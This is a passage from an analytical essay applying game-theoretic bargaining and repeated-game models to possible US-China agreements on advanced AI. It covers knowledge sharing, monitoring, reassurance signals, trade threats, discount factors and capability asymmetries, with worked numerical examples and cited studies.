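Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. If the penalty for losing were only 1 a period, the leader would not share at any gap, because it would have too little to fear from a race. If the penalty were 8, the leader would share at a gap of 3, although the follower would now refuse at a gap of 2. In the finish-line example, by contrast, a larger prize only made cheating more tempting.

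The outcome also depends on α, the value of basic knowledge. With the other numbers unchanged, a follower that is far enough behind drops out without a bargain if α is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant follower would keep racing, but the leader is willing to share to avoid the failures that the follower's research would cause. Above 0.5, the leader loses too much by sharing unless the follower is close enough to threaten its lead, and if α is high enough, the leader won't share whatever the gap.

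Nobody knows how to translate a gap of two units into months or model generations, so we can't tell from the example whether the American lead falls in the workable range. But the example suggests that a bargain rejected today might become acceptable if the gap widened or narrowed.

### Why money can fail where knowledge works

If the leader paid the follower in cash instead, the gap would widen with every discovery. Suppose the follower would give up racing even without payment once it was five units behind. The leader would stop paying at that point. At a gap of four, the follower knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it has reason to race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four, which gives the follower reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. This is a version of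 Powell's commitment problem. Paying everything at once doesn't help, because the follower could take the money and race.

Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant. The follower's threat to resume racing is as strong after twenty discoveries as it was at signing, so the leader still has a reason to share.

Cash is sometimes the better choice. If discoveries are slow, payments may last long enough to satisfy the follower, and Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash works. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but TAI is a long way off. In 2026, AI discoveries are coming quickly, but TAI may not be far off. A follower that expected TAI next year would have little time to benefit from what the leader shared.

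The model also assumes that a follower can stop research for years and then restart at full strength. Researchers who have moved to other work would probably need time to rebuild their programme, which would weaken the threat.

### When each side can hide its research

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It can't use its secret discoveries openly, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, the follower would gain from cheating this way, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the follower has no wish to cheat, because secret research costs money while the leader's discoveries are free, and a small chance of reaching TAI first may not be worth the expense.

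In another version, the follower can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one unit on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery. If the leader makes too few discoveries, it may have nothing left to give when a transfer is due. The follower can't distinguish this from cheating, so the bargain collapses. Both countries may still prefer this arrangement to an immediate race if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too valuable and each has only a small chance of leading to TAI.

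In each version, only one country's conduct is hidden, so neither shows that a bargain would hold if both countries could cheat unseen. That is the more likely situation between Washington and Beijing.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and American intelligence had judged that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final version committed its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. On this reading, the objectors were close enough to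 a bomb to worry the superpowers, but not close enough to refuse a deal.

Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the NPT was a bargain of this kind. He points out that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely.

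The superpowers already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty, so a country that joined was not giving up a chance to build it first. China would be giving up a chance to be first if it left TAI to the United States.

### Sharing benefits or sharing power

Many recent proposals would give the follower something other than the knowledge needed to build advanced AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) describes three approaches: sharing resources, access or profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents such sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier.

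China is a harder case, because it has an advanced AI programme to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. Benefit sharing includes monetary aid, new medicines and monitored use of older models. Giving China unmonitored access to the best American models, or a real say in how the United States uses them, would be power sharing. The essay argues that benefits alone might not persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI, because the United States could later break its promises and leave China with little in return for stopping.

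The essay suggests several ways to share AI while protecting the American lead. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, or let other countries use a model over the internet without giving them the weights, so that it could cut off access at any time. This is safer for the leader, but it makes the agreement less likely to enforce itself. A follower that uses a model without learning how to build one falls further behind, as it would if it took cash instead, and the leader loses its reason to keep the service running.

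One remedy in the essay is for China to halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The threat to restart would weaken if the leader kept advancing. It would be more credible if both countries slowed down, or if the leader shared knowledge as well as access. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers hard commitments to share benefits probably infeasible for technical reasons, which may leave only softer ones that a government could abandon.

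Sharing anything more useful could instead speed up the race. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* warns that with enough of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese developers might train models that compete with American ones. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. Chips are particularly risky to share because they support new research, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares only finished discoveries.

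Sharing even finished discoveries could be dangerous. The model assumes that a discovery is as likely to produce TAI at a high level of knowledge as at a low one. If shared knowledge instead made a sprint to TAI faster, a follower that broke the agreement in its fifth year would be more dangerous than one that broke it in the first, even if it were just as far behind the leader. Stafford and Trager accept that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research may be better than sharing. Defensive tools, such as protection against biological weapons, are safer to share, but a country deciding whether to give up advanced AI would probably want more than these in return.

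A joint laboratory would go furthest towards sharing power. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, propose one with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and profits equally. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles may reasonably run, but two runners who are level should call the race off.

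The follower in the example above, only one unit behind, refuses to stop because it would have to give up TAI entirely, a large sacrifice when it has a good chance of winning. It might still accept a joint laboratory, which would give both countries TAI at about the same time. The closer the race, therefore, the more power the leader must share. A leader that is well ahead has less reason to accept equal control, especially if each further step ahead is worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib agree that in such a race the country in front has more reason to press on. They also think the joint laboratory would have to remain at the frontier, or each country would suspect the other of secretly having something better.

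### Convincing a rival that the leader will not abuse its advantage

A country that accepts second place may fear what the leader will do next. In Stafford and Trager's example, that fear is part of κ, the harm from losing. If the follower expected to lose only 2 a period while the leader still feared losing 4, the bargain would hold at a gap of 1 as well as 2. Reassuring the follower can therefore widen the range of workable agreements without transferring more technology.

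In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure its rivals. They are mainly concerned with preventive war, which a rival might risk if it thought the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten its survival. They examine four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that make a promise easier to believe because they require a sacrifice.

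| Signal | When the leader pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI models refuse to help attack other countries |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good conduct | Money or chips placed with a third party |

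Breaking a pledge would damage America's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make America keep it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care what other governments thought.

Sunk and installment costs have a different weakness. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained America and 50 to an aggressive one, which plans to exploit its advantage afterwards. The aggressive government would accept any cost that the restrained one would accept to win trust, so the rival can't tell which government it faces by seeing America bear that cost.

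A refundable deposit can work because only a government that attacks would lose it. If America put up 60 and would forfeit it by attacking a rival, an aggressive government would lose 60 to gain 50, so it would hold back. But if advanced AI raised the value of the advantage to 500, a deposit of 60 would no longer deter an attack. The government that made the promise may also lose office before anyone can test whether the promise holds.

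An agreement would have to specify when America would get its deposit back, because an aggressive government could wait for the refund. Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement similar to Plan A's, with American chips housed abroad indefinitely as the deposit. An America with overwhelming military power might be able to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

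More ambitiously, America could try to make abuse impossible by building AI systems that lacked dangerous capabilities or refused to use them against other countries. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. A rival would also have to be sure that America had no secret systems and that the restricted ones would not help build unrestricted successors.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage. A less certain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall danger is 10 per cent. Modest measures that cut the 40 per cent to 20 would halve the overall danger to 5 per cent, which might be enough for the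 rival to prefer a deal to a race or a war.

### Threatening to throttle trade

If generous terms are not enough, the United States could penalize China for refusing. In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed threatening to throttle trade with China to win limits that bind both countries, rather than a deal that leaves China permanently second.

A threat has one advantage over a payment, because the leader has to carry out a threat only if it fails but has to make a payment if the offer works. Suppose that joining is worth 2 to China and racing is worth 3. A threat to impose trade losses of more than 1 would be enough to make China join, if China believed it. But restricting trade would hurt the United States too, so if China refused, Washington would carry out the threat only if it expected to gain more than it lost, for instance by slowing Chinese AI or making its next threat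 more believable.

China can also make threats. In autumn 2025, it restricted shipments of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to The Wire China, this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year truce. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, the Trump administration was holding off on new controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, describe the resulting stability as dependent on each side being vulnerable to the other.

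This weakens the case for one-sided coercion, since China has shown that it can retaliate. It is less of a problem for a mutual agreement, because if each country could hurt the other through trade, each could punish a breach without racing. That matters most when a race would be so dangerous that the threat to start one isn't credible.

Pressure can also make a rival less vulnerable to further pressure. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that American export controls introduced from October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Each advance toward self-reliance reduces what China would lose if Washington cut off trade. As that threat weakens, an agreement that rests on it could fail, even if China found it worthwhile to sign. Cash deals, by contrast, unravel because the follower's threat to race weakens.

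*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues for maximum pressure alongside a narrow dialogue. It judges that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. If so, Washington has a reason to want leverage, but it would also have to maintain that leverage for as long as the agreement lasted.

The United States has not settled on either sharing gains with China or pressing it to join. In early December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expected a middle path. A middle path could make both US promises and threats harder to believe. China gains by joining only if it expects the pressure to stop once it complies. The United States had eased its controls on chips such as the H200 by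 May, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, but it tightened other chip restrictions in November.

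## How much patience an agreement needs

Offers to share gains and threats to cut trade both encourage a country to comply today by changing what it expects to receive or lose later. How much those later payoffs matter to it depends on the discount factor, δ. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0), a trigger strategy sustains mutual restraint if δ is at least 0.5. The discount factor measures more than impatience, so this condition may be harder to meet than it seems, even though few governments would value next year's security at only half of this year's.

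### What goes into the discount factor

A later payoff may count for less because a country prefers its benefits early (time preference), because the contest may be over by then, or because the country may not survive to enjoy it. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a model of collusion among peer reviewers, defines δ as time discounting multiplied by the chance that the relationship lasts another round. Adding survival gives

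δ = time preference × chance that the contest continues × chance of survival.

Suppose a country's time preference is 0.95 a year and it is certain to survive. If the contest has a 50 per cent chance of ending each year, δ is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the threshold. The government is as patient as before, but it expects fewer years in which its rival could punish it for cheating.

Experimenters use the same idea to create a discount factor in the laboratory. The AI race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so δ is 0.8 from then on. The average game lasts nine rounds.

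Multiplying by the chance that the contest continues makes sense only if the contest ends for reasons unrelated to cheating. If a country could end the contest by cheating and winning, that ending would reward cheating, as in the finish-line example.

The same goes for survival. If a disaster is 10 per cent likely each year whatever the countries do, the time preference needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.56. If the danger arises only when at least one country advances, the figure falls to 0.48, because restraint now protects the future that the country cares about. (Both figures count a disaster as a payoff of 0 from then on.)

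δ also depends on the length of a period. A δ of 0.9 for one year is equivalent to 0.99 for one month and 0.59 for five years. In the formula, a period is the time a country can cheat before its rival responds, so a patient government may still have a low δ if inspectors are slow.

### Why slow detection requires more patience

Suppose a breach goes unseen for k periods. The cheat receives T in each of them and R in every period afterwards. Expressed as averages per period, compliance is at least as good when

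C ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏR,

which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the usual payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5, so the required δ is 0.5 when k = 1, 0.71 when k = 2, 0.79 when k = 3 and 0.84 when k = 4.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition in continuous time. If r is the discount rate and Δ is the time that passes before the other side detects a breach and responds, the agreement holds when

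rΔ ≤ ln[(T − R) / (T − C)].

The discount rate r and the detection time Δ matter only through their product, so halving either one helps compliance equally. Negotiators have little influence over how patient a government is, but they can pay for better inspection to detect violations sooner.

The table shows how long a breach could go unanswered before cheating became worthwhile, for a country whose time preference is 0.95 a year.

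| Chance each year that the contest ends | δ for one year | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 0.855 | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 0.76 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 0.475 | 11 months |
| 80% | 0.19 | 5 months |

Even a country that expects the contest to end soon can keep an agreement if its rival would respond within a few months. For AI, patience may therefore constrain an agreement less than the speed of a breakout does. In Gan's example, a response that took more than a year could come too late even at the start of a pause, however patient the two governments were.

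These figures depend on payoffs chosen for illustration. Dasdan, who applies a repeated game to AI governance, does not measure δ or the chance of detection.

### What the folk theorem promises

The best-known result about patience is the folk theorem. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove a version that requires punishments to be credible. If δ is close enough to 1, an endlessly repeated game between two players has a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

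In their proof, the players punish a breach only for a limited time. Each holds the other's payoff down, and then both return to the original plan. If either stops punishing early, the punishment starts again. In the example used here, two rounds of racing are enough to deter a breach if δ is at least 0.62.

A country can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by racing, so the theorem covers any feasible outcome that gives each country more than 1 on average. Some of these outcomes are much less attractive than mutual restraint. The table is based on the assumption that any breach leads to a permanent race.

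| Pattern of play | Average payoff to A and B | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Both always race | 1 and 1 | Any |
| The countries take turns to advance | About 2.5 each | 0.25 |
| Both always restrain | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| A always restrains, B advances every second round | About 1.5 and 4 | 0.84 |

In the last row, A tolerates a very unfair arrangement because the alternative is a race worth only 1 a round. Greater patience makes both mutual restraint and exploitation possible, and it never rules out racing. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium two governments will choose, or how they might move from a bad one to a good one. It also doesn't give a single value of δ high enough for every game.

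Cooperation can survive in a contest with an uncertain end, but it can collapse if both sides know when the contest will end. If both are sure to defect in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the agreement unravels backwards from there. A treaty's expiry date would not necessarily have this effect, because the countries could still punish each other after it.

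Fudenberg and Maskin show that players can cooperate even in a long game with a fixed end if each sees a small chance that the other will follow the agreement against its own interest. Both may then find it worthwhile to keep up a reputation for following it. But the theory again allows many outcomes, depending on what kind of unusual behaviour the players think possible.

### Punishments that the two sides might cancel

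Subgame perfection rules out threats that a country would gain by abandoning on its own, but it allows threats that both countries would gain by abandoning together. The threat of a permanent race is one of these, because after a breach both countries would be better off restarting the agreement.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) look for agreements in which the countries would never both prefer to switch from one part of the plan, such as a punishment, to another, such as normal cooperation. Any punishment must therefore leave the injured country at least as well off as cooperation would.

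In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats can do penance by holding back while the other advances. Suppose A has cheated and the agreement prescribes two rounds of penance. A gets 0 in each round and B gets 5, so B has no reason to excuse A. A could refuse, but it would get only 1 from racing in that round and would still have to serve the full penance afterwards. If δ is at least 0.58, A will serve its penance, and the prospect of it will deter cheating.

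A more flexible penance requires no more patience than the threat of a permanent race. If a coin toss after each round decided whether the penance was over, a δ of 0.5 would be enough. This agrees with Eric van Damme's finding that the possibility of renegotiation does not change the range of discount factors that can support cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (reported in Farrell and Maskin 1989, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*).

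Renegotiation does more damage in some other games. In Farrell and Maskin's variant of stone, scissors, paper, it leaves the players no better off than in the equilibrium of a single round. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in the proof of one of Farrell and Maskin's general results and repairs it under slightly more demanding conditions. The penance above doesn't depend on that proof, because its payoffs can be checked directly.

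This punishment may still be difficult to arrange for AI. The country that had just cheated would have to stop its research while its rival advanced, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had stopped. A country with a decisive advantage could refuse. If advancing alone was dangerous, the injured country might not want to do so. A fine in money or computer chips, paid to the injured country, would avoid that last problem while still hurting only the country that cheated.

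### Patient countries may bargain for longer

Before countries can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one. Fearon points out that patience affects the two stages differently.

In his model, two states must choose between two deals. State 1 prefers the deal that gives it x a year, and state 2 prefers the one that gives state 1 only y. Whatever state 1 gets, state 2 gets 1 minus that amount. Until one of them gives way, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. If both deals would be enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

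(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0 and each state loses 5 a year without an agreement. The average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, and two years at 5 per cent. If each state lost only 1 a year, the average delay at 10 per cent would be five years.

A patient state has more reason to hold out for a better deal, because it gives more weight to the many years in which it would enjoy that deal and minds less about reaching agreement a year late. Halving the discount rate doubles the longest detection delay at which states would still keep an agreement, but it also doubles the expected wait to reach one.

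This result is less firm than the one about enforcement. The model has other equilibria in which one side gives way immediately. It also allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can split the difference. If they can, and each knows what the other would accept, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When each side is unsure what the other would accept, long standoffs are possible again.

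Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a short time, because they have less to gain by holding out. A two-year pause may therefore be easier to negotiate than permanent rules for AI, even if the governments are equally patient in both cases. Governments that expect the contest to end soon also have less to gain by holding out, but that expectation weakens enforcement.

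If states think no deal could be enforced, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. In November 2026, Trump and Xi announced guardrails without details, which fits this prediction. It would also fit an early stage of talks about a deal that both governments thought they could enforce.

### When patience makes an attack worthwhile

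Patience barely helped compliance in the finish-line example, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it made no difference when the hazard was constant. Patience can also do harm. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) examines the case where a state can pay to remove its rival from the contest.

In the model, two countries compete in every period for a resource. They choose how many weapons to buy, see each other's choice, and then either settle or fight. A settlement divides the resource in proportion to their weapons, while a war destroys part of it and gives the rest to the winner. In some random periods, the winner of a war can also pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser, and from then on receives the whole resource without having to arm.

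If countries cannot permanently eliminate each other, patience helps sustain peace, as usual. They can live in peace without weapons as long as δ is at least two thirds, even if war destroys nothing. But if permanent elimination is possible, lasting peace becomes impossible as δ approaches 1.

To see why, suppose that the resource is worth 1 a period, war destroys a fifth of it, elimination costs 5, and the opportunity arises in one period out of ten. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

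| Discount factor (δ) | Best peace the countries can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Peace with some weapons |
| 0.5 to 0.90 | Peace without weapons |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | Peace, but with weapons whenever elimination is possible |
| Above 0.94 | Peace only until elimination is possible, then war |

Eliminating a rival means giving up a lot now for a gain that lasts for ever. If the rival is unarmed, a country that buys a few weapons when the opportunity arises is certain to win. At δ = 0.9, such an attack is worth an average of 0.48 a period, slightly less than the 0.5 from sharing the resource peacefully, but at δ = 0.95 it is worth 0.74.

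The result changes if the defeated country can recover. Suppose that in each period it has a 10 per cent chance of returning to the contest, after which the two countries are enemies. At δ = 0.95 the attack is worth only 0.21, and peace without weapons is possible again. Caro-Burnett and colleagues prove that as δ approaches 1, any positive chance of recovery is enough to make this peace possible.

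For AI, the effect of patience therefore depends on how long a decisive advantage would last. Patience would favour restraint if a country that fell behind could eventually catch up, or steal or copy the leader's models. But if the advantage were permanent, a very patient government might be the most tempted to race.

The model differs from an AI race in important ways. Weapons last only one period, whereas AI capability accumulates. The opportunity to eliminate a rival arises by chance and both sides see it, whereas a country could pursue a decisive AI advantage deliberately and in secret. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also assume that diplomacy always finds the best available equilibrium. Their model therefore shows that patient states could go to war even when diplomacy succeeds, but it offers little evidence about how likely diplomacy is to fail.

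### When one country is more patient than the other

Most of these models give both countries the same discount factor. If the factors differ, an ordinary agreement holds only if the less patient country is willing to comply. Suppose country A has δ = 0.9, country B has δ = 0.4, and each gets a payoff of 3 from restraint. A would comply but B would cheat, and A would expect this and refuse to sign.

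A could save the agreement by paying B to comply. B needs at least 3.4 a round, because (5 − 3.4) / (5 − 1) = 0.4. If A pays 0.4 at the end of each round in which B complies, A is left with 2.6 and needs a δ of only 0.6. Both countries will then keep the agreement.

The payments have to last as long as the agreement, for the same reason that a lump sum failed in Stafford and Trager's model.

If a country can permanently eliminate its rival, the more patient country may be the greater danger. In the example above, a government with δ = 0.95 would gain by attacking an unarmed rival, while one with δ = 0.8 would not. A country seeking reassurance would then have to consider both its rival's patience and what that rival could do with an advantage.

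### Governments that expect to lose office

A government may think mainly about the next election even when its country plans for decades. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) explains how turnover in office can make a government favour the present, and why such a government might sign a treaty to bind its successors.

In their model of environmental policy, a party gets extra value from spending public money while it is in power. Costs that fall after it has left office therefore matter less to it. The result is that the government multiplies all future payoffs by an additional factor, β, on top of normal discounting:

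present payoff + β(δ × next year's payoff + δ² × the following year's payoff + …).

When β is below 1, the government has a present bias. The bias is stronger if parties often lose power or disagree sharply about how to spend money. For example, if the extra value of spending in office is half of the model's basic measure of benefit, β is 0.95 for a party with a 90 per cent chance of holding power in future and 0.75 for one with a 50 per cent chance.

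Suppose that restraint lowers a government's payoff by 10 in the year it happens and raises it by 12 a year later, with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.75. Restraint now would mean losing 10 for a gain that the government values at about 8.6, so it refuses. If restraint starts next year instead, the government today values the loss at about 7.1 and the gain at about 8.1, so it is in favour. But next year's government will face the same choice and will also want to wait.

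A treaty that takes effect some time after signing lets the present government avoid the immediate burden while making it harder for its successors to delay. Harstad and Kessler argue that a promise made only at home is weaker because the next government can excuse itself for breaking it. Under a treaty, that government would also need to persuade other countries to excuse it.

This can allow treaties to have more than the two or three members that standard models predict. Suppose β is 0.8 and each country's pollution does a tenth as much harm to any other country as it does at home. Up to eight countries will then join an agreement that requires each to take full account of the harm it does to the other members. If pollution does as much harm to every other country as it does at home, the maximum is still three.

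The argument therefore applies best to AI rules that mainly protect a country's own citizens, such as safety standards that reduce accidents at its laboratories. It gives less support to a treaty to prevent loss of control over AI, because a failure in one country could harm every other country just as much.

A moderate present bias can help compliance, because a government that expects its successors to do too little without the treaty has more to lose if the treaty collapses. But a strong bias leads governments to give future punishment too little weight. With the usual AI payoffs, the lowest δ that sustains restraint is 1 / (1 + β). This is 0.5 without bias (β = 1), 0.57 when β = 0.75 and 0.67 when β = 0.5. Harstad and Kessler find essentially the same lower limit on δ for their environmental treaty.

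Countries with different political systems may also differ in how willing they are to sign. If a treaty sets a fixed duty for every member, a government with β = 0.8 will accept up to 50 per cent more environmental effort than it would make on its own, while one with no present bias will accept no increase. Harstad and Kessler point out that democracies are more likely than other countries to sign environmental treaties, as they would expect if democracies have more turnover in office.

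By that reasoning, an American president might be more eager than the Chinese leadership to sign an AI treaty that took effect a few years later. China would have reason to be cautious about such an offer, because the president would get the credit for signing but a successor would have to stop the training runs. The successor would do so only if cheating still looked like the worse choice.

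## How inequality between countries changes the incentive to defect

Two equally patient countries can still differ in how much they would gain by cheating. They may differ in capability (how advanced their AI already is), computing power (how fast they can improve it), stakes (what they could win or lose) and information (what each knows about the other). Capability and computing power mostly determine how quickly a breakout would succeed, and the stakes determine whether it is worth attempting. Either the leader or the follower can be more tempted to cheat.

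### When the leader has less to fear from a race

In the original example, a race was worth 1 a round to each country. Suppose it is worth 2 to the leader, which expects to stay ahead, and still 1 to the follower. The other payoffs stay the same (T = 5, C = 3). The lowest discount factor at which a country complies is (T − C) / (T − R), which gives

- leader: (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 0.67
- follower: (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

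The agreement holds only if both conditions are met. If both countries have δ = 0.6, the follower would comply but the leader would cheat, because the resulting race would hurt the leader less. A follower that foresaw this would not sign.

The follower could solve the problem by paying the leader. Suppose it pays x at the end of each round in which both have complied, and stops for good after a breach. Each round of compliance is then worth 3 + x to the leader and 3 − x to the follower, so their thresholds become (2 − x) / 3 and (2 + x) / 4. Both thresholds equal 4/7, or about 0.57, when x is 2/7, or about 0.29. Two countries with δ = 0.6 could now keep the agreement. This payment gives the lowest δ at which both countries would comply, since a larger one raises the follower's threshold and a smaller one raises the leader's.

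A payment can also persuade a leader to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. If racing were worth 3.5 to the leader, it would refuse an agreement worth 3. It would join if the follower paid it 0.91 a round, and both countries would then comply as long as δ was at least 0.73. The follower would keep 2.09, about twice what it would get from a race. Such payments can work for patient countries as long as the agreement is worth more to the two of them together than a race is.

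This payment compensates a country for giving up a good alternative to the agreement, rather than for its impatience, as in the previous section. It goes to the leader, whereas in most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI the leader pays.

### When the terms favour the leader

In this example, the leader is tempted to defect from an agreement with equal terms because those terms don't reflect its advantage in a race. If the terms overcompensate for that advantage, the follower is tempted to defect instead. In the table, a race is still worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the follower.

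| What the agreement is worth to the leader and the follower | Leader's lowest δ | Follower's lowest δ | δ the agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3.29 and 2.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gan gives an example in which the follower is more tempted to defect. In the baseline described earlier, each country has half of strategic control, both in a race and under the agreement. If the leader's share rises to 55 per cent, the value of a race to the leader rises from 1.0 to 1.12, and the value of the agreement rises from 2.5 to 2.68. For the follower, these values fall to 0.88 and 2.32. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to either country because it brings full control, so the follower would gain more than the leader by moving from the agreement to a successful breakout.

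In Gan's game, the fraction (T − C) / (T − R) is also the lowest chance of timely exposure that would deter a country from cheating. With equal shares, this is 32 per cent for both countries. With a 55 per cent share for the leader, it falls to 25 per cent for the leader and rises to 38 per cent for the follower. The follower also gains less from cooperating, so it will spend less on monitoring.

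| Leader's share of control | Shortest workable response window (months) | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 | 2.9 |

The two examples differ in how the leader's strength affects C, the value of the agreement. In the repeated game, greater strength makes a race better for the leader but leaves C unchanged. In Gan's game, it improves both the race and the agreement for the leader, but it improves the agreement more because the leader is more likely to survive to enjoy its control.

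A 45 per cent share makes the leader more tempted to defect than the follower, yet the agreement lasts longer. In Gan's baseline, only the follower's breakout gets faster during the pause, so inspectors can cope better with a tempted leader than with a tempted follower.

In Gan's game, the agreement can last longer when the payment goes from the leader to the follower. Suppose the leader has 55 per cent of control and pays the follower 0.18 for completing the pause, which makes the agreement worth 2.5 to each. Gan's conditions then require a window of about 7.0 months, and the agreement could last until about month 18 instead of month 10.8. Negotiators would therefore need to compare the terms with each side's prospects in a race before deciding who should pay.

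### When the follower has more computing power

A follower with more compute can do more of its own research and needs to copy less from the leader. Gan compares several followers that are all six months behind when the pause begins. In the model, research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with half the leader's compute has about 71 per cent of the leader's research capacity.

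| Follower's research capacity, compared with the leader's | Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

Catch-up time also falls faster during the pause if the follower copies less. After 24 months, the follower in the top row has 48 per cent of its original catch-up time left, compared with 28 per cent for a follower that relies entirely on its own research.

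Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start an agreement, but according to Gan's formula it would last only until about month 5.

A longer lag in the follower's capability can make up for a smaller lead in the leader's compute. If the follower copies nothing, an agreement can start only when the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with the same compute as the leader, 7.3 months behind with half as much, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter as much.

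### When the countries are equally capable

If both countries pause at the same level of capability, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the point where the pause began.

Between countries with equal capability and compute, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is nine months, an agreement can last until month 5.7. The limit rises to month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months, and to month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

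Goldstein and Salib argued that evenly matched rivals have the most reason to stop racing. Gan's results suggest that such rivals would also find it hardest to detect cheating in time. Both could be right, since rivals can have much to gain from an agreement that they can't enforce for long.

### What each country knows about the gap

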